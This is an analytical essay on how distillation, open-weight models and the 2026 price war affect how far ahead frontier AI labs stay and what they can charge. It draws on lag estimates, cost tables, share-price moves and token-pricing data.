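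Anthropic traced roughly 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot. It said they focused on agents, tool use and coding, the areas where Moonshot's Kimi K3 had its best reported results five months later. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied training K3 on such data. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) nevertheless concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

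Experiments show that a small model can learn a lot from the output of stronger models, though mostly on easy material. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on the output of three commercial models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 3% after training on questions and final answers alone, and 52–55% after training on the commercial models' written reasoning. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the same change raised its score only from 11% to 12–16%.

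*Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested a further technique, which trains the copying model to match the probabilities that a stronger model gives to each possible next token. On olympiad mathematics, this added 4.3 percentage points for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 2.6 points for one with 1.7 billion. It added nothing at 4 billion, though that model still failed more than half the problems and so had room to improve. At 8 billion, it lowered the score by a point. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so both experiments are poor guides to what a large lab could gain.

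### What a copier still lacks

Taboga gives a reason why copying works less well on long tasks. A copying model learns from situations that the stronger model got into. When it makes a mistake of its own, it ends up in a situation that its examples never covered. If it goes astray at each step with probability ε, and the steps are independent, the chance that it goes astray at least once in T steps is

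1 − (1 − ε)^T

A model with a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step has about a 10% chance of making at least one over 10 steps, and a 63% chance over 100. A model trained by trial and error has practised recovering from its own mistakes. If it recovers from nine in ten of them, its chance of an unrecovered mistake over 100 steps is about 10%.

A copier can also let its own model practise, but for that it needs chips and training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and receives a score. It can buy some of this. The House committee found that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models. The copier also needs a good base model, which it gets by training on an enormous amount of text, a stage called pre-training. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, calls K3 "somewhat distilled" and judges it closer to the frontier in the later stages of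 training than in pre-training, which fits because distillation mostly helps with the later stages.

Labs can also make copying more expensive, without charging ordinary customers more, by hiding a model's reasoning, which is what copiers most want. Most labs now withhold the reasoning or show only a summary. In *The Distillation Game*, the small model learned less from summaries than from the full reasoning, but the summaries still helped.

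A copier can't learn from answers that the stronger model refuses to give. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers gave K3 a benchmark of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 scored 32%, compared with about 76% for the leading American models. The American models took full control of the target in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 did so in none.

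The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was weak at hacking but strong at ordinary coding. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain few examples for Moonshot to copy. The testers had switched off such filters on the American models. Alternatively, Moonshot may have put less work into hacking skills.

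### Four months or eight

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed model by an average of four months, according to the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI compared models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap on a given day was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

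Under the "not significantly better" standard, an open model can count as level even with a lower score. To account for margins of error, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the results, and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Their margins of error overlap widely, so the rule could count the two as level. When Epoch AI required the open model's own score to be higher, the average delay rose to six months.

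Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used a different kind of data to estimate that the best open models trail the best closed ones by 4.4 months. The data came from the nonprofit METR, which measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, in hours of skilled human work. Mozilla found that this length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means the best closed model can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open one can. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, an open model 4.4 months behind would have reached about seven.

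The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a larger gap. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It used a statistical method from school testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, then predicts the chance of a right answer from the difference. Every extra 200 points of ability triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI concluded that V4 was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

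CAISI's joint work on K3 in July covered only hacking skills and gave no figure in months. In August, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported the British institute's own estimate that the best open models were four to seven months behind in those skills. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's hacking index and put the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese lab Z.ai (also called Zhipu), in the upper part of that range. These delays are no longer than CAISI's overall figure for V4. If filters were preventing copiers from acquiring hacking skills, one would expect a longer delay in those skills, so The Decoder's explanation can apply only to K3, if at all.

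### Why the tests give different answers

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 trails leading American models range from two to eight months. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was roughly level with two-month-old American models. DeepSeek itself acknowledged a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, and CAISI estimated eight months.

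The choice of tests explains most of this. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On one mathematics competition, which was too easy to separate the models, V4 scored 96% and Opus 4.6 scored 95%. But on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 scored 44%, Opus 4.6 scored 60% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model towards public questions, deliberately or not, but not towards questions they have never seen. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made V4 look bad.

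*How far behind are open models* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. It measured the time from when a closed model first passed a given score to when an open model did, usually checking at every five percentage points. The delay was roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

The lag measured on private benchmarks could be somewhat overstated. People who run private tests often avoid sending their questions to Chinese labs, so they use open models hosted by other companies, where faulty set-ups can lower the models' scores. OpenAI also had some access to one of the private benchmarks, and questions from another may have leaked through the API. Both would make closed models look better than they are. But the gap may be larger in real work than in any benchmark, according to a speculative argument in the analysis, because the big closed labs have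 more customers to learn from.

A lag in months can also hide how far ahead the leader is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5, the best closed model at the time, scored 60.

When K3 was released in July, whether it had caught up with the leading models depended on the task. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages. But Mozilla reports that Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points on a test of professional knowledge work, which by the usual formula means judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time.

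### Whether the lag is shrinking

The gap shows no steady trend. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, and its newer one is a month longer. The LessWrong analysis, done before K3 came out, found that the gap was smallest when DeepSeek released R1 and had grown since. But the British institute's estimate of the gap in hacking skills was six to ten months at the start of 2025 and has since fallen.

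Mozilla's figures imply that open models are catching up fast. The length of task they can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would close the gap of 0.8 doublings in about 11 months and then pull ahead. That seems unlikely, because open models improve quickly partly because their developers learn from what the leaders have already worked out, and there will be less to learn as the gap narrows.

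The gap between open and closed models also depends on when it is measured, since it narrows with each open release and widens again with each closed one. On 1 September 2026, after K3's release, it was 5 points on Epoch AI's index, compared with the earlier average of 8. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that US chip controls and action against distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

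A month's lag behind the leading models now represents more progress than it used to. The best score on Epoch AI's index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, so a four-month lag now covers as much progress as a lag of nearly eight months did before. Mowshowitz, who thinks K3 was at least four and probably six months behind, says the gap is shorter than it used to be, but "the months are denser now".

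Even if the lag stays the same, the copy may have become good enough to sell. SemiAnalysis's *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. The newsletter Interconnects argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open ones are always catching up. Both can be true, in which case a lab loses its older markets to copies while it opens new ones.

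### The cost of following

When DeepSeek released R1, many people compared its training cost of about $6 million with the billions that American labs were spending. That figure, exactly $5.576 million, was for V3, the base model for R1. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The estimate covered V3's final training run but not earlier research, experiments or salaries. Turning V3 into R1 through reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) cost about $294,000 more in computing. Taboga notes that DeepSeek's efficiency claims were mostly self-reported and that later analyses questioned them.

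The excluded costs can easily exceed the cost of the final run. Suppose a lab tries 50 designs at a tenth of full size before it chooses one. Those experiments use five times as much computing as the final run, so if the final run costs $5.6 million, the experiments cost $28 million. A rival that learns which design worked has to pay only for the final run.

A fair comparison sets the cost of V3's final training run against the cost of other final runs. The Stanford AI Index, as cited by Taboga, put the computing for GPT-4's training at $79 million. DeepSeek released V3 about 21 months after GPT-4, and at Goldstein and Salib's rate the cost of matching GPT-4 would have fallen to about $13 million by then. DeepSeek beat that figure by a factor of two or three, with a better model than GPT-4, whereas the comparison with whole budgets suggested a factor of hundreds.

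The table makes the same comparison for later models. It gives Epoch AI's estimates of the computing used to train each model, in trillions of trillions of operations, with the model's score on the index in brackets.

| Leader | Follower | Delay | Computing, leader | Computing, follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (126) | DeepSeek V3 (133) | 21 months | 21 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142) | DeepSeek R1, May 2025 version (142) | 3 months | 33 | 4.0 |
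| GPT-5 (150) | Kimi K2.5 (148) | 6 months | 66 | 5.8 |

The followers used between a sixth and an eleventh as much computing as the leaders. Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and outsiders have tended to overestimate how much computing Anthropic uses, so the true gaps may be smaller. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet took half as much computing as the table shows, DeepSeek used a quarter as much as Anthropic rather than an eighth.

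The earlier example assumed that a copier pays a fifth of what the leader pays, which looks about right or even too high for final training runs. The ratio for total development cost is unknown, because neither leaders nor followers publish what they spend on research for a given model. A follower that wants to keep up must also pay to copy each new generation.

### When better methods matter more than chips

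On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the lab's own record of its progress, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better ways of training rather than more chips, has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure.

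At GPT-4's cost per operation, 10^26 operations would cost about $380 million, and newer chips do the work for less. Many companies could raise that much. This weakens Amodei's argument that high entry costs will limit the industry to three or four firms, at least if the entry cost is the price of a training run. It also supports the view that competition will strip the labs of profit, because rivals can use a new method on the chips they already have.

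But someone has to find the method first. Suppose it costs $2 million of chip time to test an idea, and one idea in fifty works. A lab would spend $100 million on average to find one that works, while a rival that heard which one it was would spend only $2 million. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A lab with ten times as many chips can test ten times as many ideas, and it profits from each discovery until rivals learn of it. On this account, the main cost of entering the market is research, which a newcomer can avoid only by staying behind the leading labs.

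Distillation doesn't reveal a lab's training methods. Claude's answers show how it solves a problem, but not how Anthropic trained it so cheaply. Competitors have to learn that from staff or publications, or rediscover it themselves. Stopping distillation would therefore protect only part of a lab's advantage, and copiers that relied on distillation would still have to match the leaders' training methods.

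The leaders may now be finding such methods faster. In November 2026 OpenAI published the perplexity of 13 models after pre-training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithm of perplexity had been falling about seven times faster since February than in 2022–2025. Bigger training runs might explain part of the change. OpenAI tested the models on its private code, so outsiders can't run the same test on open models to see whether they are keeping up.

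Anthropic has three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and the November one scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, its best public model. Comparisons of released models therefore understate Anthropic's lead. Outsiders can't distil an unreleased model, but Anthropic can't sell access to it either and can only use it internally, for example to speed up research.

### How investors reacted to R1 and K3

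Taboga's October 2026 study compares how share prices moved when R1 and K3 came out. It measures the change in closing prices from the first day of a short window to the last. The window is 24 to 27 January 2025 for R1, because investors took several days to react, and 15 to 17 July 2026 for K3.

| | R1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
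| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu | Not yet listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | Not yet listed | −17.1% |

The American market fell by the same amount both times, but different companies took the losses. Taboga attributes the difference to R1's low cost. R1's output tokens cost $2.19 per million, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview, and DeepSeek seemed to have trained the model for very little. Investors concluded that AI would need fewer chips.

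K3 was close to the frontier in both ability and price. Its output tokens cost $15 per million, half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but it used so many more of them that running a standard set of tests cost only 29% less. It was also the slowest of the six models that Taboga compared. Investors learned that there was one more supplier of nearly the best models. This most hurt companies in the same position, such as Zhipu, which until then had the highest-scoring open-weight model. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also publish good open models, but they have other businesses to sell them through, and their shares barely fell or even rose.

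Taboga describes these price moves without claiming that the releases caused them. Companies were reporting earnings in both windows, and in July investors were also revaluing chip companies while the war between the United States and Iran escalated again. The prices for Anthropic and OpenAI, which fell by 1.8% and 5.0% after K3, come from futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges. With only two events, other explanations are easy to find. Nvidia's 17% fall, on a day when the wider market lost 1.5%, is the hardest move to explain without R1.

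Investors were also wrong about R1. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. Cheaper tokens led people to use many more of them.

Taboga concludes that open-weight models move profit to other parts of the chain without destroying it, and that the companies most at risk are those that sell nearly the best model and own little else. This is close to Teece's argument about complementary assets. It also means that copying is risky for the copier. Moonshot was reportedly seeking a stock-market value of about $30 billion after K3, on annual recurring revenue of about $300 million, and the next open release could do to Moonshot what K3 did to Zhipu. Moonshot also couldn't serve everyone who wanted K3 and temporarily stopped taking new subscribers.

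## What buyers pay for the best model

A lab that is four to eight months ahead of its copiers profits from the lead only if buyers pay extra for the better model. The price of a fixed level of ability, such as answering science questions as well as GPT-4 did in 2023, falls very quickly, but the price of the best model on sale often stays the same from one release to the next. In 2026 the price of the best model rose before the labs began undercutting each other.

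### The same ability for less

Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of matching well-known models' scores on six benchmarks fell. It fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. The data ran from April 2023 to March 2025, and the fastest falls all came in the final year, so Epoch AI was unsure they would last.

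Other measures show prices falling more slowly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It also cites a study in which "cost-of-pass", the expected cost of getting one correct answer, fell by a factor of about 25 a year on one set of mathematics problems and about 3 a year on another.

The OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80% in 27 months, or by roughly half each year. This is much slower than any of the rates above, probably because the index covers the whole market, while Epoch AI looked for the lowest price of a model that reached a particular score.

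The number of sellers also grew. The OECD counted 9 developers offering language models for reasoning, coding and similar work in January 2024, and 47 in April 2026. The number of active text models rose from 22 to 453. Du measured market concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the sellers' market shares. The index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, which is like going from two sellers of equal size to five.

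Few of the newcomers sell closed models. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the number of companies with models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for tokens, grew from 43 to 85 during 2025, while the number making closed models stayed at 10 from April onwards. Most of the OECD's 47 developers therefore limit what the leaders can charge for older abilities but do not compete for the lead.

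### The newest model holds its price

Demirer and colleagues collected prices from OpenRouter from July 2023 to December 2025, with daily prices from late 2024, and matched them with scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The price of a GPT-4-class model fell by a factor of 1,000 in two years, but the average price buyers paid hardly changed. During 2025 it stayed near $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens.

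Buyers spent the savings on better models. The median token came from a model that scored 0.30 at the start of the year and 0.44 at the end, on a scale where GPT-4 scored 0.24.

Makers of closed models rarely cut a model's price after launch. Prices changed in 0.9% of usage-weighted weekly observations for closed models and 10.5% for open ones. Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at almost the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so customers got a better model without Anthropic earning much more per token.

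The best models became more expensive in the first half of 2026. In May, the investor Tunguz listed GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, Claude Opus 4.7 at $5 and $25, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $2 and $12. OpenAI's flagship price had fallen for a while before rising again. In June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $10 and $50, twice the price of Opus. *The Price of Progress* reports that the cost of running frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, partly because newer models generate many more tokens before they answer.

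Buyers paid much more for the last few points of quality. Taboga gives the cost of running the Artificial Analysis tests on each model in July 2026: $712 for GLM-5.2, which scored 51; $2,437 for Kimi K3, which scored 57; and $5,631 for Fable 5, which scored 60. The tests cost nearly eight times as much to run on Fable 5 as on GLM-5.2, for a score nine points higher.

But a high score doesn't guarantee a high price. In Demirer and colleagues' data on 152 models, the score alone explained only about 10% of the variation in input prices, and models with the same score could differ in price by up to a factor of 100. Accounting also for whether a model was open, whether it could reason at length and how much text it could take in raised the explained share to 42%. Of these, openness had by far the largest effect, with open models costing about 87% less than closed models with the same score.

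### The discount that buyers turned down

Open models are cheap because any company with enough chips can host one. In September 2025, only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5, while 16 companies sold DeepSeek-V3, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). Nagle and Yue found that open models supplied about 20% of tokens on OpenRouter from May to September 2025 but received about 4% of revenue. In one September week, Anthropic took in $2.7 million through the site, while DeepSeek, the leading maker of open models, took in $76,000.

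Nagle and Yue's paper gives two figures for how much more closed models cost, so reports of it disagree. The average price over the summer, weighted by use, was $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, or about eight times as much for closed models. In a week-by-week comparison from May to September, open models cost on average 15.66% as much as closed ones, which makes closed models about six times as expensive. The lower multiple fits the paper's revenue figures better, because if closed models were eight times as expensive, open models' 20% of tokens would have brought in about 3% of revenue, not the 4% they report.

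Nagle and Yue then estimated how much buyers could have saved. For each closed model in use each week from June to August 2025, they looked for an open model that was cheaper and scored higher on a benchmark. Qwen 235B, for example, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science questions (75% to 67%) and on coding (52% to 46%) and cost $0.18 per million tokens instead of $2. Whenever such a model existed, they assumed all of the closed model's use switched to it and added up the savings.

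The savings came to 57–80% of what buyers had spent, depending on the benchmark and on which open model they chose when several qualified. The median was 70.6%. Applying the median to an estimated 2025 market of $35.1 billion gives annual savings of $24.8 billion, the source of the widely quoted $25 billion.

The market estimate is the weakest step. Nagle and Yue projected it from a survey of 150 companies by the investment firm Menlo Ventures. They took the survey to show $8.6 billion of spending in the first half of 2025. Demirer and colleagues cite the same firm for a rise in spending from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year. If those are yearly rates, and growth continued at the same pace, companies spent about $10 billion in 2025 and could have saved about $7 billion.

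The saving also assumes that a higher score means a better product. Nagle and Yue note that buyers may have had good reasons to stay with closed models, such as trust in the seller or the cost of switching, so their figure reflects the value of those reasons to buyers as much as it does waste. Some of the saving didn't require an open model, since the labs' own small models were often cheaper and better than the ones people were using. Nagle and Yue find that the open models people did use saved them much less, between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year. Nagle is also at the Linux Foundation, an open-source organisation.

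By the middle of 2026, many more buyers were choosing cheaper open-weight models. By Tunguz's count, these models had 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens that could be classed as open or closed. Their discount had also shrunk. Tunguz calculated that in July the median open-weight model near the frontier cost only about 15% less than GPT-5.2, although the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, still cost about 90% less.

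### What OpenRouter leaves out

Much of this evidence comes from OpenRouter because it is one of the few places where outsiders can compare the prices and use of competing models. Nagle and Yue estimate that it handles less than 1% of the market. Its customers are mainly app developers, many of them at start-ups, and programming accounts for nearly half of its tokens. OpenRouter took most of 2025 to serve 100 trillion tokens, as many as Microsoft's Azure served in a single quarter.

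OpenRouter's data leave out the contracts that large companies sign with Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and the discounts in them. They also leave out subscriptions to ChatGPT or Claude, and models that companies run on their own machines. Nagle and Yue think people who sign up for a site with hundreds of models are more willing than most to try open ones, which would make closed models' share of the whole market even larger than in their figures.

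YipitData, a market data company, found that the average token price on OpenRouter fell by about 15% in the first three months of 2026. But among companies that buy models through the big clouds, it found that effective prices didn't change meaningfully and customers kept choosing premium models.

Demirer and colleagues checked some of their results against Azure's records from July 2023 to June 2025 and found that most tokens there also went to models well below the frontier. But Azure offered mainly OpenAI's closed models at the time, so its records can't show whether large companies would have preferred Claude or Gemini. (Three of the four researchers also work for Microsoft or Amazon, which sell these models.) OpenRouter's data is therefore useful for studying how buyers behave when switching is easy, but it is a poor guide to how much of the labs' revenue is at risk.

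### The price war of 2026

According to *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026), OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June at $5 and $30, the same prices as GPT-5.5, and a small model called Luna at $1 and $6. Four days later, Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5 at a temporary price of $2 and $10.

In mid-July Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Anthropic charged the same for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in early 2025, according to Taboga's price tables. A customer who switched from Sonnet 5 to K3 would have paid 50% more per token.

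On 30 July OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task suggests a reason. Woolf notes that, at its old price, Luna would have done worse on that chart than DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek had also been selling a small model, V4 Flash, for $0.14 and $0.28 since April.

Anthropic made Sonnet 5's temporary price permanent on 10 August. On 21 August OpenAI cut Sol to $4 and $20 for three months. On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the same $10 and $50 as Fable 5, but cut the price of a "cache read" from $1 to 25 cents per million tokens. An agent resends the whole conversation to the model at every step, so the lab keeps a processed copy in a cache and charges much less for reading that copy than for reading new text. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September, also at $10 and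 $50.

On 22 September the two labs released cheaper models within hours of each other. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol cost $2 and $10, half the promotional price of its predecessor. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cost $4 and $20, and Anthropic said it performed as well as Fable 5.1 (Nolan, 2026, *What AI slowdown?*). GPT-6 Sol disappointed users, and a week later OpenAI replaced it with GPT-6.1 Sol at the same price with cheaper cache reads. By autumn OpenAI was also offering private discounts, including 30% or more to Replit, which won it over, and 40% to DataCamp.

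The table shows how the price of each line of models changed. The last column gives the cost of a one-million-token agent session, assuming the agent rereads 970,000 tokens from the cache, reads 20,000 new ones and writes 10,000.

| Line of models | Input and output price, June or July | Input and output price, end of September | Cost of the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Luna | $1 and $6 | $0.10 and $0.50 | 18 cents → 2 cents (−91%) |
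| OpenAI Sol | $5 and $30 | $2 and $10 | 89 cents → 24 cents (−73%) |
| Anthropic Opus | $5 and $25 | $4 and $20 | 84 cents → 47 cents (−43%) |
| Anthropic Fable | $10 and $50 | $10 and $50 | $1.67 → $0.94 (−44%) |

Fable's advertised input and output prices didn't change, but an agent's session with it became 44% cheaper. Woolf puts the saving at 70–75%, which would require cache reads to make up almost the whole bill. Either way, anyone who tracks only input and output prices would miss the top model's price cut.

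Every model in the table had also improved by the end of September, and in Woolf's experience GPT-6.1 Sol performed about as well as Astra. If so, the price of Astra-level performance fell by 80% in 26 days. Anthropic cut the price of Fable 5.1-level performance by 60% in three weeks. In both cases the cheaper model came from the same lab, long before any copier could have caught up. A lab whose main rival releases a model every few weeks can therefore lose the premium on its best model much sooner than you would expect from the estimates of copying speed.

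### Lower costs, subsidy or rivalry

The labs say their costs have fallen. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 "requires less compute to serve than Opus 5", and OpenAI credited better caching and inference. If lower costs were the whole explanation, prices would fall mostly when a more efficient model came out, and gross margins would stay about the same. Opus 5.5 fits this pattern well, but Luna fits it badly because OpenAI cut the price of the same model by 80% in 34 days. Either the cost of running Luna fell steeply in those five weeks, or its launch price was far above cost.

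Lower costs also don't explain why buyers get the savings. In the earlier three-firm example of Amodei's argument, a $10 fall in the cost of a task lowers its price by $7.50, and the sellers keep the other $2.50. A single seller would lower the price by only $5, and two Bertrand sellers would lower it by the full $10. If the labs are passing on all their savings, as both said they were, that is a sign of stiff competition.

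So far, the price cuts do not look like a subsidy, in which labs would sell below cost with investors' money to win customers, then raise prices once those customers depend on them. Anthropic made its temporary price permanent, and OpenAI replaced its three-month discount after one month with a price half as high. Anthropic also made an adjusted operating profit in the third quarter, when most of these cuts happened. Luna's new price was still higher than what DeepSeek charged for V4 Flash, so it was not necessarily below cost either.

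That evidence is stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI, and it doesn't rule out subsidies on particular products such as subscriptions. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* also interprets fast-falling API prices as a sign that providers are putting growth ahead of short-term profit, which a lab can do without selling at a loss. According to Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026), both labs were preparing to sell shares and needed to show Wall Street a sustainable business. This gave them reason to pursue growth, but also to avoid losing money on every sale.

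Rivalry should produce price cuts in quick succession, with the deepest where buyers have the closest substitutes, and both happened. Prices of the small models, which compete directly with cheap open ones, fell by about 90%, while the input and output prices of the most capable models didn't fall. The economists at the Toulouse School of Economics had expected something similar. In their model of a lab facing a cheap open rival, buyers with low-value work leave whatever the lab does, buyers with high-value work stay, and the lab does best by cutting prices for those in between. OpenAI did cut the price of Sol, its middle model, by 60% or more, but it cut Luna's even further, so it evidently hadn't given up on the buyers with low-value work.

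Ara Kharazian, an economist at the corporate spending platform Ramp, told Nolan that the labs' price war was making it harder for them to profit. Kharazian said optimistic investors assume that better models will command higher prices, but technologies don't normally reach the market that way. Better engineering probably let the labs afford the price cuts, while competition between the two labs and with open models probably determined how much of the savings went to customers.

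### Why bills rise when prices fall

When prices fall, the labs' revenue also falls unless buyers purchase enough more to make up the difference. Whether they do depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is above one, total spending rises as the price falls. Economists call it the Jevons paradox when using a resource such as coal more efficiently leads people to use more of it in total.

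Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity from open models that several companies hosted at different prices. They compared the daily tokens sold by hosts of the same model, so differences in quality between models couldn't distort the result. They also controlled for speed, each host's usual popularity and daily changes in demand for the model. By this estimate, the elasticity is 1.11, so a 10% price cut increases use by about 12% and spending by about 1%.

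Most of that response probably came from customers moving from one host to another, which doesn't increase total demand. OpenRouter also sends requests to cheaper hosts by default, so some of the response was automatic. The researchers concluded that the elasticity for the whole market was well below one, and that price cuts don't raise total spending in the short run. They left open that price cuts might raise spending over years, as companies find new uses.

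In 2026 spending rose while prices fell. Fortune (2026) reports from Ramp's data that the effective price American businesses paid fell by 41%, from $1.15 per million tokens in March to 68 cents in September. A business would have to use about 70% more tokens to spend as much as before. At Vercel, which routes developers' requests to models, the cost per token had fallen by October to 43% of its April level. Total spending there still rose, so customers must have used more than 2.3 times as many tokens. *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) cites a report in which the trading firm Citadel Securities found the same pattern for AI spending overall.

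For example, suppose a company has 1,000 tasks worth more than $6 each and another 20,000 worth between $1 and $6. At $6 per task, it buys 1,000 and spends $6,000. If the price falls to $1, it buys all 21,000 and spends $21,000. Spending can also rise when buyers move to better models, as they did in 2025, or hand work to agents, which use many more tokens per task. Agents may also account for part of the fall in the average price per token, since most of the tokens they use are cheap cache reads.

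The lab's profit can fall even when buyers spend more. If serving one of those tasks cost $3 before the price cut, the lab earned $3,000 above its running costs. If the cost then fell to 90 cents, the lab would earn only 10 cents on each of 21,000 tasks, or $2,100. Its revenue would have more than tripled, but its gross profit would have fallen by 30%. The companies that supply chips and computing would have done much better, because there would be 21 times as many tasks to run. Morgan Stanley, which Mills also cites, argues that cheap Chinese models are good for AI because they increase demand for computing. That extra demand would help Nvidia more than Anthropic.

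Anthropic's revenue kept growing after the first round of price cuts. Its annualised sales rose from more than $5 billion in August 2025 to $14 billion in February 2026 and more than $47 billion in May, according to company announcements collected in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026). Most of that growth came before the price war, when prices for the top models were holding steady, but third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, equivalent to $67 billion a year. Anthropic made the largest cut to its Opus prices a week before that quarter ended, so the effect of that cut will show up only in later accounts.

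### Sending the easy work to cheap models

A buyer can use different models for different tasks. Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 tasks, each with 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens, the size that PitchBook (2026), a research firm for investors, uses for a typical agent task. At late September list prices, GPT-6 Astra costs $1.20 per task and GPT-6 Luna costs 1.2 cents. Using Astra for all 1,000 tasks costs $1,200.

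Now the company tries Luna first and sends only the failures to Astra. If Luna succeeds on 70% of the tasks, the company pays $12 for Luna and $360 for the 300 tasks that go to Astra. OpenAI's revenue from this customer falls 69%, from $1,200 to $372. If the company had used DeepSeek instead of Luna, OpenAI would have lost only another $12. A lab's own cheap model therefore keeps the customer but recovers very little of the lost revenue. OpenAI would earn $1,200 again only if the company gave its agent more than three times as much work.

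Trying the cheap model first saves money whenever

cheap model's success rate > (cheap model's price + cost of checking its answer) ÷ best model's price

If checking its answers is free, Luna needs to succeed only 1% of the time. If a person spends 40 cents' worth of time checking each answer, Luna needs to succeed 34% of the time. Retrying Luna after a failure would help little, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, as PitchBook also notes. A task that Luna fails may also be harder than average for Astra. Buyers therefore have reason to send hard tasks straight to the best model, if they can tell in advance which tasks are hard.

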